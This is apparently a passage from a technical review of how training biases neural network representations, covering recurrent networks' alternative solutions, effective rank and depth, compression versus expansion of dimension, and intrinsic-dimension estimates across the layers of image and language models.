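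On MemoryPro, ordinary networks stored the angle on a ring of fixed points, so the direction in hidden space that represented it stayed the same throughout the delay. In the alt-1 network, that direction rotated. If a state rotates by 10° per step, for example, an angle of 30° becomes 120° after nine steps. A readout that does not account for elapsed time would give the wrong angle, but the angle can still be recovered from the state and the time.

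Such a network can keep track of the time with a second oscillation. If the two oscillations rotate at the same speed, their phase difference stays constant and can hold the memory. Qian and Pehlevan point out that their solutions resemble an existing theory of this kind. Reading out the phase difference requires a nonlinear operation, because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, which multiplies one oscillation's activity by the other's.

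This may help explain why linear decoders did worse on some of the alternatives. On context-dependent integration, a linear decoder could decode the relevant stream from an ordinary network's activity. For alt-1, and to a lesser extent alt-2, the decoder needed additional nonlinear combinations of the activity to reach similar accuracy. A neuroscientist using standard linear methods might wrongly conclude that the information was missing.

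MemoryPro is also a difficult case for Turner and colleagues' conjecture. Networks have to report the angle only at the end of the trial, but the ordinary ones consistently formed a ring attractor. Requiring the output late in the trial therefore does not always lead to varied solutions.

### Where the alternatives did better

On trials like those used in training, the ordinary networks usually did better than the alternatives. Qian and Pehlevan then tested conditions that the networks had rarely or never seen:

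- On context-dependent integration, they changed the input noise from its training level of about 0.32 and lengthened the trials beyond 100 time steps. The alt-2 network moderately outperformed the ordinary networks when the noise was high, and longer trials did not remove its advantage.
- On the flip-flop task, nearly all networks performed about equally. The alt-2 network had a moderate advantage at high noise.
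- On MemoryPro, they varied the noise from its training level of 0.1, and also the memory load, which is the delay divided by the combined length of the stimulus and the delay. The alt-1 network did significantly better than the ordinary ones when both noise and memory load were high, but significantly worse when memory load was low. The alt-2 network never did better.

In MemoryPro training, the stimulus and the delay each lasted between 10 and 80 steps, so the memory load ranged from 0.11 to 0.89. Loads near the top of that range are rare because they require a very short stimulus and a very long delay.

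These results show that the alternatives differ from the ordinary solution, since networks using the same solution should fail in the same conditions. They are weaker evidence that more complex dynamics are more robust, because each comparison involves only one alt-1 and one alt-2 network. With two candidates and a range of test conditions for every task, some advantages could appear by chance. Qian and Pehlevan cite theoretical support for the idea from Laura Ritter and Angus Chadwick, who argued in 2025 that the most efficient and noise-robust working memory requires high-dimensional rotating dynamics.

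The experiment is strong evidence of a bias in ordinary training. Gradient descent can reach other solutions when a small term is added to the error, but none of the 40 networks trained the ordinary way on each task reached them. The bias may not come from gradient descent alone, because Qian and Pehlevan also used a small penalty on large weights.

### How "different" and "the same" can both be right

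Two networks can score close to 1 on linear predictivity and still have a DSA distance well above zero. Suppose two flip-flop networks settle into one of the same eight states after each pulse, but one takes three steps and the other takes ten. If pulses are rare, both networks are at rest most of the time, and a linear map will predict one from the other almost perfectly. DSA compares how each state leads to the next, so it can detect the difference in speed.

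Whether a DSA distance seems large also depends on what it is compared with. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary networks with one another and used the distance between two halves of one network's activity as the baseline, so even small differences between networks stand out. Qian and Pehlevan compared ordinary networks with alternatives they had trained to be different, and on a plot that includes both, the ordinary networks look like a single group.

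The studies also used different tasks. Qian and Pehlevan chose tasks whose usual solutions involve attractors, and they note that solutions to timing tasks are already more varied. Turner and colleagues used two timing tasks. Huang and colleagues included delayed discrimination, for which Turner and colleagues had found both slow points and limit cycles.

The length of training may also matter. Huang and colleagues' standard flip-flop networks trained for at most 38,400 updates, with no general penalty on weight size. Qian and Pehlevan used smaller batches but at least a million updates, with the small weight penalty throughout. Such a penalty keeps pushing a network towards smaller weights after it has learned the task. For linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that solutions with the smallest possible weights all have the same representation, apart from a rotation or reflection.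 Long training with a weight penalty could therefore remove differences that Huang and colleagues' networks still had when training stopped, but the two studies differ in several other ways that might explain their results.

Despite their different wording, the two groups agree that on tasks with a natural attractor solution, ordinary networks tend to find the same kind of attractor but differ in details such as speed, geometry and weights.

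### One corner of the possible solutions

Researchers have worked out mathematically the range of possible solutions for context-dependent integration. Pagan, Tang and colleagues trained rats on a version of this task in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024). The rats heard a series of clicks and, depending on the context, had to judge either which side most clicks came from or whether most were high or low in pitch.

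The analysis assumes that the brain or network adds up evidence along a line attractor, whose direction is the same in both contexts. A click pushes the activity in a direction i, and the activity then settles back onto the line. Near the line the dynamics are approximately linear, so the total distance moved along it is the dot product s · i, where s is called the selection vector and depends on the recurrent dynamics. To solve the task, s · i must be larger when the click's feature is relevant than when it is not. The difference between the two contexts is

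Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

where Δ means the change between contexts and a bar means the average over them. The input change Δi can be split further into a part along the line and a part perpendicular to it, which gives three components. The table shows an example of each, for a line that runs along the first axis:

| Component | s when relevant, irrelevant | i when relevant, irrelevant | Movement when relevant, irrelevant |
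|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector modulation | (1, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | 1, 0 |
| Direct input modulation | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1, 0 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | 1, 0 |

In all three examples, the activity ends up moving the same distance. With direct input modulation, the difference between contexts appears at once. In the other two cases, the click first pushes the activity off the line, and the difference develops as the activity returns. Any solution of this kind is a mixture of the three components, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle with one component at each corner.

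When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from random starting weights, most ended up near the selection vector modulation corner of the triangle of possible solutions. They also built networks at chosen points throughout the triangle, and these solved the task too. The trained networks therefore covered only a small part of the possible solutions.

The rats varied more than the trained networks. In recordings from seven rats, the difference between contexts developed at widely varying speeds, even between the two features in one rat. This speed also predicted how much weight a rat gave to early and late clicks (correlation −0.73, with the sign expected from the theory). The recordings mainly measure how much of a solution is direct input modulation, so they do not give each rat's exact position in the triangle. But they suggest that a large set of ordinarily trained networks can miss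 solutions that animals use.

Most trained networks use selection vector modulation, which requires recurrent weights of at least rank 2, even though networks of rank 1 can solve the task by changing the inputs. Training therefore does not favor recurrent weights of the lowest rank, and a solution is not necessarily the simplest just because most trained networks find it.

### Low-dimensional activity with high-rank weights

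Two networks can also share the main part of a solution but differ in weak components that matter for new inputs. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, studied such components in networks that had to remember a location. A simulated animal moved along a track and received a reward for stopping in a particular zone. On half of the training trials nothing marked the zone, so the network had to work out the animal's position by adding up its speed.

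The first two principal components of the activity formed a loop that represented position along the track. When Hawes and Nolan held these two components at their reward-zone values, the network stopped everywhere on the track, so the components controlled behaviour. The network could track location with only four components, but its performance suffered. Earning more than 99% of the rewards took 15 components, or more than 35 on trials with unfamiliar speeds.

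To study the weights, they used singular value decomposition to split the recurrent weight matrix into rank-1 modes, ordered from strongest to weakest. The two strongest modes produced most of the activity in the first two principal components. In the network they examined most closely, keeping only the five strongest modes was enough to earn more than 75% of the rewards at the usual speeds, but earning more than 99% took at least 224 modes. When the speeds were halved, a network with 128 modes earned no rewards on trials without a marker.

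The weak modes correct errors in the position estimate. When the speed changed suddenly, the activity in the two strongest modes first moved too far or not far enough, and the full network corrected this on the next time step. When Hawes and Nolan removed all but the two strongest modes before that step, the error remained. They found a similar correction in networks that navigated a two-dimensional maze. With only 64 modes, these networks still earned the maximum reward, but they took less efficient routes and represented their position less accurately than with all the modes.

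Similarity measures that depend on variance can miss components that hold little variance but matter for performance. In one network, the sixth principal component held only 4.1% of the variance, but setting it to zero reduced performance on trials without a marker by 93%. A second network that reproduced everything except that component would still predict about 96% of the first network's activity, so the two would score as almost identical on linear predictivity even if only one could reliably find the reward.

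Hawes and Nolan's results also show that low-dimensional activity does not imply low-rank weights. But they do not show that the task requires high-rank weights, because the networks had all their modes during training and lost some only afterwards. Some of the weak modes may be left over from the random starting weights, and the rest of the network may have adapted to them during training. A network restricted to a few modes from the start might learn to correct its errors in another way.

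## When training compresses a representation and when it expands it

Huh and colleagues found that the hidden activity of deeper feedforward networks has a lower effective rank. This is the best-known evidence that such networks tend to use few dimensions, though part of the effect is present before training. Other experiments show that training can also add dimensions, mainly when the inputs have too few for a linear readout to solve the task.

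### Random networks

Huh and colleagues first tested untrained networks. They built networks of 1 to 16 layers with 32 units per layer, drew 4,096 random sets of weights, and gave the networks 256 random inputs. For each network, they computed the effective rank of the table of similarities between hidden vectors. Networks with more layers tended to have a lower effective rank. This held for linear and ReLU networks, and for normal and uniform distributions of weights.

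In linear networks, effective rank falls with depth because the layers' weight matrices are multiplied together. Suppose each layer passes on one direction at full strength and halves another. One layer has singular values of 1 and 0.5 and an effective rank of 1.9, while eight layers together have singular values of 1 and 0.004 and an effective rank of 1.03. The strong directions of random layers don't line up exactly, so their effective rank falls more slowly. But Huh and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide linear networks with independent, normally distributed weights, adding a layer never raises the effective rank.

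One conjecture is that as depth grows, a larger share of all possible weight settings gives low-rank embeddings, so training is more likely to end at one. That share depends on how the weights are sampled, however. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so all its singular values are 1, and a linear network built from such matrices keeps its full effective rank at any depth. The conjecture is therefore about the effect of depth in networks with independent random weights, which are a common starting point for training.

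### Trained networks

Huh and colleagues then trained networks to reproduce a linear map of known rank. They used fewer training examples than weights, so many solutions fitted the examples perfectly. Training moved the effective rank towards that of the task. Networks of every depth reached zero training error, but the deeper ones still had lower effective rank. Networks with four or eight layers did best on new data. In a separate comparison, effective rank also fell with depth for six nonlinear activation functions.

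To test whether gradient descent caused rank to fall with depth, they trained linear networks of up to eight layers with stochastic gradient descent and five other methods. The others included an evolutionary algorithm and a random search that kept the best of 100,000 sets of weights. Rank fell with depth under all six methods, so the effect is not specific to gradient descent.

Random search comes closest of these methods to testing the volume conjecture, because it samples weights without following a gradient. But it was the only method that did not reach zero training error. It therefore repeats the first experiment's finding that low-rank networks are common among random networks, but doesn't show that they are common among networks that solve the task.

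Deep networks also start with lower rank than shallow ones, which might explain why they have lower rank after training. Huh and colleagues tested this by giving shallow networks the same low-rank distribution of starting weights as a 32-layer network. After training, the shallow networks still tended to have higher rank than the deep ones, so starting at low rank is not enough to end at low rank. The reverse test would be to start deep networks at full rank, for example with orthogonal weights, and see whether training lowers their rank.

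These experiments do not separate simple representations from simple functions. In a linear network, the rank of the hidden activity closely follows the rank of the map from input to output. Two networks that fit the same examples with different ranks therefore usually compute different functions, which is why their errors on new data differ. By contrast, the toy networks with hidden vectors (x, 0) and (x, x²) computed the same function.

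### Redundant linear layers

Huh and colleagues also used extra depth to improve image classifiers. They replaced a weight matrix W with a product such as W₂W₁, with no nonlinearity between the factors. If the middle layer is wide enough, the product can equal any W, so the added depth doesn't change which functions the network can compute.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, replacing each linear layer with four raised the accuracy of a six-layer network from 57.0% to 63.5%. Replacing each with eight raised it to only 61.5%. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, doubling the number of linear layers raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the eight-layer AlexNet, 0.9 for ResNet10 and 0.4 for ResNet18. ResNet34 and deeper ResNets did not improve.

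Huh and colleagues take the shrinking gains as support for their view that too many layers can push the rank too low. However, the ResNets also have residual connections, which AlexNet lacks, so the networks differ in more than depth.

If low rank caused the gains, then penalising effective rank directly should produce them too. Huh and colleagues tried this and several other penalties on the six-layer network. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

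| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank starting weights | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Penalty on effective rank | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Penalty on the sum of singular values | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Penalty on total absolute weight | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Two linear layers in place of each one | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Two linear layers plus penalty on total absolute weight | +2.8 | +6.3 |

Penalising effective rank made almost no difference to accuracy. The gain of 0.2 points is within the variation between runs, which was up to 0.3 points. The accuracies don't show how far the penalty lowered the rank, so it may have been a poor way to lower it. But a penalty on total absolute weight, which does not target rank, helped much more.

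Low rank may therefore accompany the gain without causing it. Extra linear layers also change the steps gradient descent takes, which could improve accuracy in other ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that a penalty falls short because the extra layers combine the biases of gradient descent and of the way the weights are arranged.

### Networks too deep to fit the task

Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 64 units per layer to reproduce linear maps with ranks from 1 to 64. Shallow networks reached zero training error, but deeper ones did not, and their error grew with the rank of the map. Huh and colleagues cite this as support for a low-rank bias.

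But these deep networks had not found a solution, so their failure cannot show a preference among solutions and could instead reflect trouble with optimization. Huh and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each network, varied the size of the starting weights, and trained for 24,000 passes through the data. They found no settings that worked, but acknowledged that some might exist. They had the same trouble with a deep linear network, even though it has a perfect solution in which one layer computes the map and the others pass the result on unchanged.

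*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) gives further reason to suspect optimization. Everett measured the effective rank of the input–output Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in each input affects each output. In a linear network, this matrix is the product of all the weight matrices. Its effective rank before training predicted which networks would train successfully on CIFAR-10. During training, error signals travel backwards through the same layers, so if the Jacobian has only a few strong directions, the early layers get little information about the other directions. Low rank would then be an obstacle to training rather than a sign of a preference for simplicity.

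The same limitation can help when the training data are noisy. When Huh and colleagues added fixed noise to the target outputs, shallow networks fitted the noise perfectly, while deeper networks could not and did better on noiseless test data.

### Inputs with too few dimensions

Sometimes a network needs more dimensions than its inputs have. Suppose it must output "yes" for the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "no" for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but a plane does if a hidden layer adds the product xy as a third coordinate. This raises the participation ratio from 2 to 3. A later layer can then keep only xy, which lowers the ratio to 1.

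*Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks* (Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues, 2022) attributes robust representations to a balance between compression and expansion. *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods* (Farrell, 2020) describes experiments that show when each occurs. The inputs came from 60 clusters of points, each randomly assigned one of two labels. A recurrent network of 200 units received a point for one time step, ran without input for nine more, and then had to output the label of the point's cluster.

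Farrell varied the number of input dimensions and the strength of the starting weights. Strong random weights make a recurrent network chaotic, which means that small differences between hidden states grow over time. This can spread similar inputs out into new directions. Some networks started strongly chaotic, and others started near the threshold, at the "edge of chaos". After training, the results were as follows:

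| Inputs | Starting dynamics | Dimension during the delay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dimensions | Either | Falls sharply | Perfect |
| 2 dimensions, sent to all units | Edge of chaos | Rises a little | Lower |
| 2 dimensions, sent to all units | Strongly chaotic | Rises until about step 7, then falls | Nearly perfect |
| 2 dimensions, sent to only two units | Edge of chaos | Hardly rises | About 75% |
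| 2 dimensions, sent to only two units | Strongly chaotic | Rises, with no clear fall | Nearly perfect |

The 200-dimensional inputs give the clearest evidence of a bias towards fewer dimensions. Training compressed the network's hidden activity even though a flat boundary already separated the two labels and training only the readout would have been enough.

With two-dimensional inputs sent to all units, the strongly chaotic network expanded the activity before training, and training added the compression at the end. When the inputs reached only two units, training increased the dimension beyond what the chaotic starting weights had produced. The networks that started at the edge of chaos also needed more dimensions, but training did not add enough, so training doesn't always expand a representation when the task requires it.

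Farrell links compression to better generalization. A new linear classifier, fitted to the trained network's activity for 80% of the clusters, also correctly labeled the other 20%. But the network had already learned the labels of all 60 clusters during its own training, and because the labels were random, it could not have predicted them for clusters it had never seen. The result shows that training had arranged the clusters by label, which makes them easy for a new classifier to separate.

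Compression can also make a network slower to learn a new task. The strongly chaotic network had kept more variation within each class than the network that started at the edge of chaos, and it learned faster when Farrell replaced the data with a new set of clusters.

Feedforward networks showed a similar contrast. They compressed high-dimensional inputs from layer to layer, but expanded two-dimensional inputs in the early layers before compressing them in the later ones. Farrell also trained VGG-11, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Before training, the participation ratio was fairly constant across layers. After five passes through the data, it rose in the early layers and fell in the last ones.

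Recanatesi and colleagues had found the same rise and fall in intrinsic dimension in a network trained on images of clothing and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the pattern existed before training. Training slightly raised the local dimension in the early layers and significantly lowered it in the final ones. In the ResNet, however, training raised the global dimension in every layer, so whether it compressed this network's final layers depends on whether dimension is measured locally or globally.

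When Recanatesi and colleagues doubled the size of each intermediate layer in the clothing network, the dimension of its representations hardly changed. This suggests that the task and the training process determine the dimension, rather than the number of units.

### Noise and the choice of optimizer

Recanatesi and colleagues attribute the compression to noise in training. SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the weights fluctuate. Suppose the readout weights vary randomly around w with variance σ². For a target output y, the squared error is then on average

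(y − w · h)² + σ²|h|²

The second term penalises all hidden activity. Training should therefore remove activity in the readout null space, which adds to this term without reducing the first, and keep activity that helps to separate the classes, which can reduce the first term by more than it adds to the second. In line with this, Recanatesi and colleagues found stronger compression when they added noise to the weights during training. Their calculation assumes independent noise of equal size in every weight, but they note that the noise in real SGD is correlated.

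Farrell's experiments only partly support this explanation. Many feedforward networks developed low-dimensional activity when trained on one example at a time, but not when trained on all the examples at once. However, networks with tanh units and a cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of error for classifiers, compressed even without random batches. Significant compression appeared with RMSprop and Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight, but not with plain SGD.

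Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, report that compression also disappeared in the recurrent task when they replaced RMSprop with plain SGD. The network then learned lazily, meaning that training barely changed its hidden activity and so could not compress it. Noise can therefore encourage compression, but it is not always necessary or sufficient.

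Their review lists three conditions that encourage compression:

- a loss that rewards ever-larger outputs, such as cross-entropy, combined with hidden units whose activity has a limit, such as tanh units
- large random variation during training
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights

To test the role of random variation, Farrell and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with dropout, which randomly turns off units during training. Dropout brought images of the same class closer together relative to images of different classes, under both SGD with momentum and RMSprop. This kind of compression tightens clusters but does not necessarily reduce the number of dimensions, because the clusters can shrink towards single points that together still span many directions.

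### Regularization and generalization

Regularization methods, such as weight decay and dropout, discourage a network from overfitting. *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022) found that common regularization methods all lowered the intrinsic dimension of last-layer activations in image classifiers, measured on images held out for validation.

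Excessive regularization, however, lowered validation accuracy even as the last-layer dimension kept falling and training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. The early layers had become worse at extracting features from the images. A low last-layer dimension can therefore mean either that the network has discarded irrelevant variation or that it never extracted useful information.

The same work examined grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later, and suddenly, starts to give correct answers on new data. The last-layer dimension dropped suddenly at the same time as this improvement, but the correlation doesn't show whether the drop caused it.

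These results agree with Huh and colleagues' experiments with linear networks, in which the best depth depended on the task. Deeper networks did better on new data when the map to be learned had low rank, and shallower ones did better when it had high rank.

### Residual connections and normalization

Huh and colleagues' main experiments used plain stacks of layers. Most current networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalization, which rescales the activity to a standard size. Residual connections weaken the effect of depth on rank, at least before training. In the earlier example, each layer multiplied two directions by 1 and 0.5. A residual connection raises these factors to 2 and 1.5. After eight layers, the weaker direction is still 10% as strong as the other, and the effective rank is 1.36 instead of 1.03.

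Huh and colleagues saw this in linear networks trained on a low-rank task. The effective rank fell as they added layers, but in networks with residual connections it levelled off after about eight layers, with or without batch normalization.

Everett studied the feedforward blocks of transformers, the networks behind current language models, and found that the position of the normalization affects how the rank of the Jacobian changes with depth. The original transformer normalized after adding each block's output to its input (Post-Norm). In random networks of this kind, the rank collapsed with depth despite the residual connections. Most current models normalize only the input to each block (Pre-Norm), and in these networks the rank levelled off at a moderate value.

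The difference arises because the sum of the blocks' outputs grows with depth in a Pre-Norm network. Each new block adds about the same amount to a larger total, so later blocks change the activity proportionally less and remove less rank. Everett argues that this is a drawback because the deep layers then act more like a collection of separate shallow networks than like successive steps of one computation. The analysis leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words.

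A network that preserves rank at initialization may still lose it during training. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) proves that deep linear ResNets are biased towards low-rank maps. It also finds that, with appropriate settings, nonlinear ResNets are biased towards functions with a low bottleneck rank, which a network could compute even with only a few units in one of its layers. Residual connections therefore do not necessarily remove the bias.

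Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found that adding depth can lower rank even without weight decay. They trained deep linear networks to sort inputs into ten classes, and the effective rank of the outputs fell as they added layers. Matrices with fewer strong directions lose less of their size when multiplied together, so a low-rank network can produce larger outputs, and a lower training error, from weights of the same total size. This advantage grows with depth. Greater width pushed towards higher rank, which may help explain why wide networks do not always reach low-rank solutions.

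Garrod and colleagues suggest that these low-rank solutions may generalize worse, because they make the network more confident but separate the classes less well. Their linear networks have no residual connections, so the result does not show whether the depth effect holds in current architectures. A more direct test would be to train Pre-Norm networks of different depths to the same error and compare the effective rank of their hidden activations before and after training.

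## Dimension across the layers of vision and language models

Large pretrained networks are expensive to retrain under different conditions, so researchers mostly measure existing ones. In image classifiers and transformers, the estimated intrinsic dimension usually rises in the early layers and falls later. A 2026 proof shows that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from layer to layer, so these estimates must be measuring something else.

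### Image networks

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They took 500 images from each of the seven largest categories and estimated the dimension of each category separately. In the VGGs and ResNets, the estimated dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about 20–40% of the way through the network, then fell towards the output. It rose less in AlexNet.

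Dimension estimates for the last hidden layer, based on about 2,000 training images from all categories, ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with lower estimates tended to make fewer errors on new images (r = 0.94). This correlation doesn't show that lowering the dimension would improve a network, because the 14 networks also differ in depth and design. The experiments on excessive regularization showed that last-layer dimension can keep falling while accuracy gets worse.

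Ansuini and colleagues also tested an untrained VGG-16 and found nearly the same estimated dimension in every layer, so training had raised it in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. They also trained a small network on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels. The network fitted the training images perfectly, but its estimated dimension rose in the second half of the layers instead of falling. Whether gradient descent reduces the dimension of the final layers therefore depends on the data.

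Another control suggests why the estimated dimension rises at first. Ansuini and colleagues changed the brightness of each digit image by a random amount, the same for every pixel. This stretched the cloud of images along one direction, and the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, but the estimate now rose in the early layers, which it had not done with the original images. The early layers may be removing variation, such as overall brightness, that dominates the input but is irrelevant to the label.

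In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it took about 200 principal components to capture 90% of the variance, while TwoNN estimated the dimension at about 18. The number of components also changed across layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that the activity lies on curved surfaces. When they generated a Gaussian cloud with the same covariances as the real activity, TwoNN's estimate was far higher than for the real activity and kept growing with the sample size.

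### Transformers

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied ESM-2 transformers, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in proteins, and iGPT transformers, which learn to predict the next pixel of an image. The researchers averaged the hidden vectors of all the tokens in each protein or image, then applied TwoNN to these averages.

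| Family | Parameters | Estimate at the first peak | Estimate after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million, 650 million, 3 billion | 20, 25, 32 | 5 to 7 |
| iGPT | 76 million, 455 million, 1.4 billion | 25, 28, 32 | about 22 |

Larger models had higher peaks, but the estimates after the peak were similar within each family. The estimate rose again near the output of ESM-2, which Valeriani and colleagues attribute to the need to recover individual amino acids. The two larger iGPT models had a second, shallower peak.

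The profile was flat before training. In the ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters, the early peak appeared within the first 10,000 of 500,000 training steps. The estimates in the middle layers decreased mainly between steps 10,000 and 30,000, so expansion came before compression.

The layers with low dimension estimates also grouped related inputs best. In ESM-2's middle layers, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its superfamily (a group with common ancestry and similar structure), even after Valeriani and colleagues excluded close relatives. In the last hidden layer, about 40% did.

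Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured five language models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each has 32 layers with 4,096 units. They gave the models 20-token passages from three collections of text, in batches of 10,000, and used Gride to estimate the dimension of the last-token vectors at each layer. The estimates were in the tens. In four of the models, the main peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from layer 17 to 23.

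The peak depends on both training and meaningful text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the estimated dimension stayed low in every layer. Across Pythia checkpoints, the estimate grew in every layer as training went on.

Cheng and colleagues disagree with Valeriani and colleagues about where meaning emerges. They trained classifiers on each layer to detect, for example, whether two words had been swapped or whether a sentence described events in an implausible order. Accuracy was at or near its highest during the peak, whereas Valeriani and colleagues found the clearest meaning after it. The methods may explain the difference. A trained classifier can pick out information in directions with little variance, but the nearest neighbours that Valeriani and colleagues used mostly reflect the directions with the most variance. Information could therefore be present at the peak and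 only later dominate the distances between inputs.

Language models that predicted text better tended to have higher peaks in dimension, although the correlation was weak (−0.46 between peak height and prediction error, p = 0.09). Good prediction was more strongly associated with a peak that started in an earlier layer (0.65 between starting layer and prediction error, p = 0.01). Both correlations use 15 points from five models, so the points are not independent.

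### What pretrained models can show about a bias

Pythia's dimension estimates rose during training, which refutes the claim that training reduces the estimated dimension of every layer.

These dimension measurements are harder to use as evidence for a simplicity bias, because they include no alternative solution to the same task. An untrained model cannot do the task. The shuffled-label experiment keeps the network and the images the same but changes what the network has to learn, and random labels may simply need more dimensions.

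Qian and Pehlevan's similarity penalty produced such alternatives for small recurrent networks. For language models, Cheng and colleagues propose constraining the dimension of particular layers and observing the effect on language processing. If removing the constraint from one layer increased the number of dimensions it used but left the model's accuracy unchanged, the extra dimensions would not be needed for that accuracy.

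### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer's objection starts from a property of nearly all network layers. A function f is Lipschitz if it can increase distances by at most some fixed factor L:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The factor can be large, but it must be finite. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a Lipschitz layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension. They define dimension by the share of the data within a small distance r of a point. In d dimensions, this share shrinks in proportion to r to the power d as r approaches zero. The proof then runs as follows:

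1. Take a point x whose surroundings have dimension d, and let y = f(x) be its position after the layer.
2. The layer moves every point within r of x to a position within Lr of y.
3. The ball of radius Lr around y therefore holds at least as much of the data as the ball of radius r around x, roughly r to the power d.
4. If y's surroundings had a higher dimension m, the ball around y would hold only about (Lr) to the power m. For small enough r, this is less than step 3 requires, so m cannot exceed d.

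For example, suppose d = 1, m = 2 and L = 10, with other constants ignored. At r = 0.001, the ball around x holds 0.001 of the data, but the ball of radius Lr = 0.01 around y would hold only 0.01² = 0.0001, so at least nine-tenths of the points in the first ball would have to be missing from the second.

TwoNN, Gride, and Levina and Bickel's method all estimate this quantity, so a rising estimate cannot reflect a rising dimension. A constant downward bias would not explain the rise either, because if an estimator always gave half the true value, its estimates would still never rise from one layer to the next.

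The proof assumes that every layer is Lipschitz. Linear layers, convolutions, ReLU, pooling, residual connections and the usual forms of normalization all are. Standard attention is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded, so the proof covers attention if the hidden activations are bounded. Some models also contain abrupt switches, such as sending each input to one of several subnetworks. A switch isn't Lipschitz, but if there are finitely many subnetworks and each one is Lipschitz, the argument applies to each separately.

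Schulte and Rügamer extend the proof to data that lie on several separate surfaces with different dimensions, such as one for each category of image. When they measured categories separately in ResNet-34, the estimated dimension still rose.

### Text has dimension zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer prove a stronger result. A vocabulary contains finitely many tokens, so all possible finite prompts can be listed one after another. Each prompt and position gives one hidden vector in a given layer, so the possible vectors can be listed too. If one of these vectors has probability c, then a ball of any radius r around it holds at least c of the data. This share does not shrink to zero with r, so the dimension is zero in every layer.

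Schulte and Rügamer argue that this result does not carry over to images. A computer stores an image as a finite set of numbers, but those numbers approximate light that varies continuously. One can imagine a smooth transition between two images, but no such transition exists between two words.

The result also limits what we can conclude about language models from the first theorem. If every layer has dimension zero, the true dimension cannot distinguish between layers, so a useful measurement has to describe how the points are arranged at some larger scale. Ten thousand towns on a map also have dimension zero, but the distances between neighbouring towns show that they are spread over a surface.

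Measuring dimension at realistic distances, rather than in the limit of zero distance, can also explain the rising estimates in image networks. Suppose 500 points are spread evenly over a strip 10,000 units long and 1 unit wide. Each point's nearest neighbour is typically about 10 units away, so the strip looks like a line and TwoNN gives a value near 1. A layer that divides the long coordinate by 10,000 is Lipschitz and turns the strip into a square. The estimate then rises to about 2, although the true dimension is 2 throughout.

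This happened to the digit images with random brightness. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the same explanation for estimates that rise near the input. In its own convolutional networks, trained on artificial data, the estimate only fell with depth.

### What the estimates follow instead

Schulte and Rügamer gave 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text, to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what drives the estimates. They used Gride to estimate the dimension of the vectors at the final position, comparing distances to neighbours at six scales, from the first and second nearest to the 32nd and 64th. In all three models, the averaged estimate rose in the early layers.

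The estimates rose because the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If a point's two neighbours are at distances 1 and 2, and both move 3 units further away, the ratio of the distances falls from 2 to 1.25, which raises the estimate. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, so the estimates dipped.

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of this spreading:

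- The number of units cannot explain it, because every layer has 4,096.
- The average cosine similarity between prompts changed little across layers. It was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.
- The hidden vectors grew longer from layer to layer, in step with the distances between neighbours.

Growth in vector length cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying every vector by the same number leaves the ratios unchanged. In the convolutional networks tested, the vectors tended to get shorter with depth.

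The entropy of the variances along the principal components matched the dimension estimates most closely. This entropy is the logarithm of an effective rank computed from variances. It and the estimates rose and fell in much the same way in the language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

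A Lipschitz layer can increase that spread without raising the intrinsic dimension. For instance, a layer could turn x into the pair (x, x²) from the earlier toy network. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1, this raises the participation ratio from 1 to 1.6. But if x can take any value between −1 and 1, the pairs form a curve, which is still one-dimensional.

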